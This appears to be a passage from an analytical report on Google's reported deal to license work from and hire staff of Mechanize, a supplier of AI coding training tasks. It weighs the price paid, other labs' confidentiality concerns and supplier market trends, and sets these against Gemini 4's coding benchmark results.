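The remaining possible explanation for the price is that companies are overpaying for anyone connected with AI coding. A threefold rise on a valuation less than four months old is striking. The Next Web also repeats a weak argument from the technology site Wccftech, which pointed out that Apple pays Google roughly $1 billion a year to use Gemini, while Google might pay $1.5 billion to a company of 35 people to make Gemini better at coding. Apple pays every year for a finished model, and a supplier that earns such fees has good reason to spend some of them on improving its product.

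The Contextual AI deal is better evidence, and it suggests that Google was not overpaying for AI researchers in general. If it were, it would probably have paid more than $100 million for a group of more than 20 that included a chief executive. Even after a generous allowance for their pay, Google valued them at a fraction of the reported price for Mechanize's staff, so it was clearly distinguishing between kinds of expertise. Prices could still be inflated only in coding, where several of the world's richest companies wanted the same few people at once.

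In such a contest, a buyer may also pay to keep a team away from its rivals. If the licence is non-exclusive, it gives Google little such protection, because Mechanize can sell the same technology to OpenAI or Anthropic. Rivals would then lose access only to the staff who join Google, and only while they stay there. 鞭牛士Bianews' account gives no sign of another bidder, whereas Google's offer for Windsurf's leaders followed Windsurf's $3 billion agreement with OpenAI. Without a known rival offer, it is difficult to say whether competition pushed up the price or Google started with a high offer.

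The sum is easiest to justify as a way to save time, since Google could afford it and had already lost several months. It would be hard to justify for the tasks alone, or for a skill that other engineers could learn in a year. Whether the deal is worth the money also depends heavily on how long the recruits stay. On Axios' figure, Google paid at least $90 million for each of the roughly 22 months that Shazeer stayed after the Character.AI deal. If the Mechanize group stays as long, $1.5 billion comes to about $68 million a month, though Google would pay less than that if much of the money depends on their staying longer.

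## Mechanize, its customers and Google's models after the deal, to December 2026

Under its new chief executive, Guive Assadi, Mechanize does not appear to have released an essay, a benchmark or a product between the deal and early December. It also does not appear to have explained how it will keep other customers' orders separate from Google. This is weak evidence of trouble, because most of its work is confidential and Besiroglu had co-written its best-known essays.

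Mechanize can build less than before the deal unless it has hired replacements. If 21 of its 35 employees remained, its output would fall from roughly 1,750 tasks a year to 1,050. If Google was a customer, it may also need to buy less from Mechanize, since it now employs people who can do the same work.

### What other labs might fear

A lab that orders training tasks reveals much about its plans to its supplier. Suppose it asks for 500 tasks about moving old databases to new software, then rejects similar tasks three months later because its latest model passes nearly all of them. The engineer who handled the order would know what the lab was working on and that it succeeded, perhaps long before the model's release.

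Engineers who moved to Google took whatever knowledge of this kind they had with them. Confidentiality agreements normally forbid them to pass it on, and there is no sign that anyone has. But what they remember could still influence their work. Someone choosing training data for Gemini could favour a subject because a rival once paid heavily for it, without revealing anything confidential.

Other labs can't undo this by cancelling their contracts. Google's licence is reportedly non-exclusive, which would let Mechanize keep selling to anyone. Whether other labs order more work now depends on whether Google would learn about it. New tasks designed around a rival's needs could stay private if the licence covers only work that existed on the day of the deal, but Google might receive them if it also covers future work.

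The licence could also make it harder for Mechanize to charge the higher price for exclusive tasks, because it can't promise exclusivity for anything Google has licensed.

### How far the Scale AI case applies

The obvious precedent is Scale AI, which several labs largely stopped using after Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025 and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Google was reportedly Scale's largest customer and among those planning to leave, so it would have little reason to be surprised if OpenAI or Anthropic largely stopped using Mechanize.

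Scale's customers have more reason to worry about ownership, though. Meta is entitled to nearly half the value of Scale's future profits, so a lab that stays with Scale helps to finance a competitor. Google has no reported shareholding in Mechanize. Besiroglu may still own shares, but that would give him a reason to want the company to keep its customers' trust. Mechanize also had a tie to Google from the beginning, through Jeff Dean's early investment, and could still describe its customers as the leading AI labs. A small personal stake is much less worrying than a former chief executive working for a competitor, but labs do seem to tolerate some connections.

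The two companies also sell different things. Much of Scale's business was organising human labour, which its competitors could supply quickly. Mechanize sells unusually hard coding tasks, which should be more difficult to replace, and that gives customers a reason to stay. But the tasks were hard to replace because of the engineers who built them, and many of those engineers now work for Google. A lab might stop buying because the new tasks were worse, and outsiders could not tell whether it had left for that reason or over secrecy.

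Labs don't always abandon a supplier that has exposed their information. After hackers stole data from Mercor, its chief executive said every leading lab had increased its purchases from the company. Scale also survived, and it wrote a set of 124 technical questions about software that is one of the three tests in the Coding Agent Index, described in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*.

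The precedent therefore makes some lost orders likely but is little help in estimating how many. Mechanize is also more vulnerable to losing customers than Scale was, because it is so small. If it had three customers that each paid it the same amount and one left, it would lose a third of its revenue at once. The money from Google could cover such a loss for years, depending on how much of it the shareholders left in the company.

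### Other suppliers since August

Investors have continued to fund companies that build environments. In October, Plato raised $16 million for its simulated offices in a Series A, usually a startup's first large round. Stanciuc named Nava Ventures as the lead investor. The round suggests that investors still expected there to be an independent market after Google's deal, though Plato may have agreed the terms before that deal.

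Reific, a startup from the Y Combinator programme, launched on 10 November with environments in which the data changes while the agent works. An agent might, for example, watch readings from a wind farm or a bioreactor and act before conditions get worse. The grader checks the agent's work against what happened in the recorded data, so it doesn't need an expert's answer. According to TrustList's *Reific* (2026), the company trained an open model on these environments and raised the share of unseen tasks the model solved completely from 25.6 to 39.5 per cent, with no loss on general benchmarks. If the unseen tasks came from the same families as the training tasks, the gain shows that practice helps with similar work but is weaker evidence that it helps with other work.

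Both companies are working outside coding, Mechanize's main subject. Two startups are too few to establish a trend, but the choice makes sense. Coding already has many suppliers, and a program can build many coding tasks from public repositories, while refinery records are much harder to get.

Benchmark makers are another source of demand. In November, SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test with 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. Fourteen specialist data companies helped to make the tasks, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). That averages about 15 tasks per company, so the work is probably worth more to these companies as advertising than as income.

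Mercor's purchase of Deeptune in July remains the clearest example of one supplier buying another. It is harder to tell whether the labs have begun to build more environments themselves, because they rarely announce such work. Google's deal is a step in that direction, since it moved more than a dozen environment builders from a supplier to a customer.

### Gemini 4 and its coding scores

Google released three Gemini 4 models in the ten weeks after the news that it had finished hiring from Mechanize on 11 September.

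| Model | Date in 2026 | First users | Days after 11 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | A small group of cybersecurity partners | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | Selected users, then the public from 10 November | 47 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Developers, businesses and paying subscribers | 68 |

*Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) described a long gap at the top of Google's range, which Argon ended. Argon won 14 of the 19 tests in Google's own comparison, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still had the best coding average (Actu Alt Plus, *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark*, 2026). On the broader Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), which gives coding a quarter of the weight, Argon scored 50 and Opus 5.5 scored 58. Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places on the index.

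Carbon was a much larger improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 on the Intelligence Index, the highest score at the time. It also scored 59 on the separate Coding Agent Index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 62. Carbon solved 51 per cent of the tasks on FrontierCode 1.1, and Opus solved 56. Google's best published score on that version in August was 43.6, for the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash. Artificial Analysis said Google had "historically underperformed" in this area.

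A 3-point gap is small on this index, whose current version combines 322 tasks in three equally weighted tests. With scores near 50 per cent, chance in the choice of tasks could move a result by up to about 6 points either way. Comparisons between models are more precise because every model attempts the same tasks, but Carbon and Opus were close. Carbon did much worse on Google's own Android programming test, where it was well behind Claude Sonnet 5.5.

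Carbon's overall lead lasted less than three weeks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that by 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the index and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second. The next day Google released Neon, which Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) presented as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. Neon entered the index in third place, according to Radar Digital's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

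Neon beat both rivals on LiveBench 2.0, which has seven groups of tests, including coding and long agent tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported an average of 87.4 per cent for Neon and 84.9 for the two models tied for second. The average also covers design, research and data analysis, so Neon could lead it without being the best at coding.

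Kan and colleagues were less impressed, calling Neon a big improvement for Google but "still overrated". They judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the best model overall but poor at software engineering, and found Fable 5.2 clever but expensive. If the 206 tasks are spread evenly across fields, each field has only about 19, and a score near 50 per cent in one field could be off by more than 20 points. Their verdict on OpenAI's coding is therefore tentative.

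DoNews' *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon AI模型，聚焦编程与科研* (2026) makes a stronger claim for Google, putting Neon first on a coding agent index at its highest setting. The item carries a notice that an AI model wrote it automatically, so it is not enough to establish a lead. The evidence suggests that Google went from well behind on long coding tasks in May to competing for the top places in the autumn. Anthropic probably still had the better coding agent in October, and the November results don't settle who leads now.

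### Whether developers have switched

Google benefits little from good scores if programmers keep using Claude Code and Codex. It does not appear to have updated the number of Antigravity users that Pichai gave in July, so it is unknown whether Antigravity has gained users since Gemini 4.

Gemini 4 Carbon costs outside developers less than Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, according to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026), and Google added a temporary discount. Antigravity also gained a preview feature in which several agents divide up a project and check one another's work. But individual subscribers need one of Google's Ultra plans to use Carbon in Antigravity, and the cheaper plan costs $99.99 a month in the United States.

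On 28 October, the day Google announced Carbon, Artificial Analysis published results for Copilot Fusion, a system from the code-hosting company GitHub that divides work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It scored 2 points below Opus 5.5 on the Coding Agent Index, at half the cost per task, without using Gemini. This suggests that Google was still behind in coding, but it is weak evidence of what developers prefer, because GitHub belongs to Microsoft, a competitor of Google, and Carbon was not yet on general sale.

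### How much the Mechanize staff contributed

Google's models got better at coding after it hired from Mechanize, but they were already improving fast. Its Flash models had gained about 25 points on DeepSWE in roughly the six weeks to 2 September, mostly before Besiroglu's colleagues could have contributed much. One would expect a continued rise in October from the earlier trend alone.

The timing makes a large contribution to Argon especially unlikely. Google had begun pre-training Gemini 4 by July and unveiled Argon 19 days after it completed the hiring. New staff have to learn the company's systems, choose data, run small experiments and persuade the people in charge of the main training run to use the results.

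The deal could have had more influence on Carbon and Neon, because the recruits may have arrived just as Google was preparing mid-training. Google's Flash models had also shown that later training could produce large gains in three weeks. If Google licensed finished tasks, it could have used them for RL before the engineers had settled in. Argon and Carbon have the same standard price and cost almost the same to run on the Intelligence Index, at $7.68 and $7.76 a task. They may therefore share a base model, in which case Carbon's nine-point advantage came from later training, during the weeks when the Mechanize group was at Google.

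But Carbon also improved in areas that have little to do with coding environments. Its accuracy on factual questions was 10 points higher than Argon's, and its largest gain on a test of office work was in presentation. Engineers who specialise in coding tasks are unlikely to account for either improvement, so Google probably made other changes too.

Other people could also have improved the models' coding. Barret Zoph, who had led post-training at OpenAI, joined Google in August to work on RL and post-training, which give a coding agent much of its skill. Google had also set up its special coding team and agreed to hire the Contextual AI researchers in the spring. Its August reorganisation is another possible cause, although Nusca (2026) wrote in *sudden shakeup at google deepmind* that Hassabis's new title formalised a move away from daily management that was already under way.

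The Coding Agent Index measures each model together with its harness, the software around the model. Artificial Analysis ran Carbon in Antigravity's command-line program and Opus in Claude Code. IT之家 noted that Varun Mohan, who came from Windsurf in 2025, runs Antigravity. Google's previous licence-and-hire deal, with Windsurf, may therefore have contributed to Carbon's 59 points.

Google could measure the Mechanize group's contribution by training two copies of the same model, one with the group's data and one without. Singhal and colleagues did this with rollouts in mid-training and found a gain of 3 points on SWE-bench Verified. An effect of that size would be valuable to Google, but nobody outside the company could separate it from the effects of other changes between two generations of Gemini.
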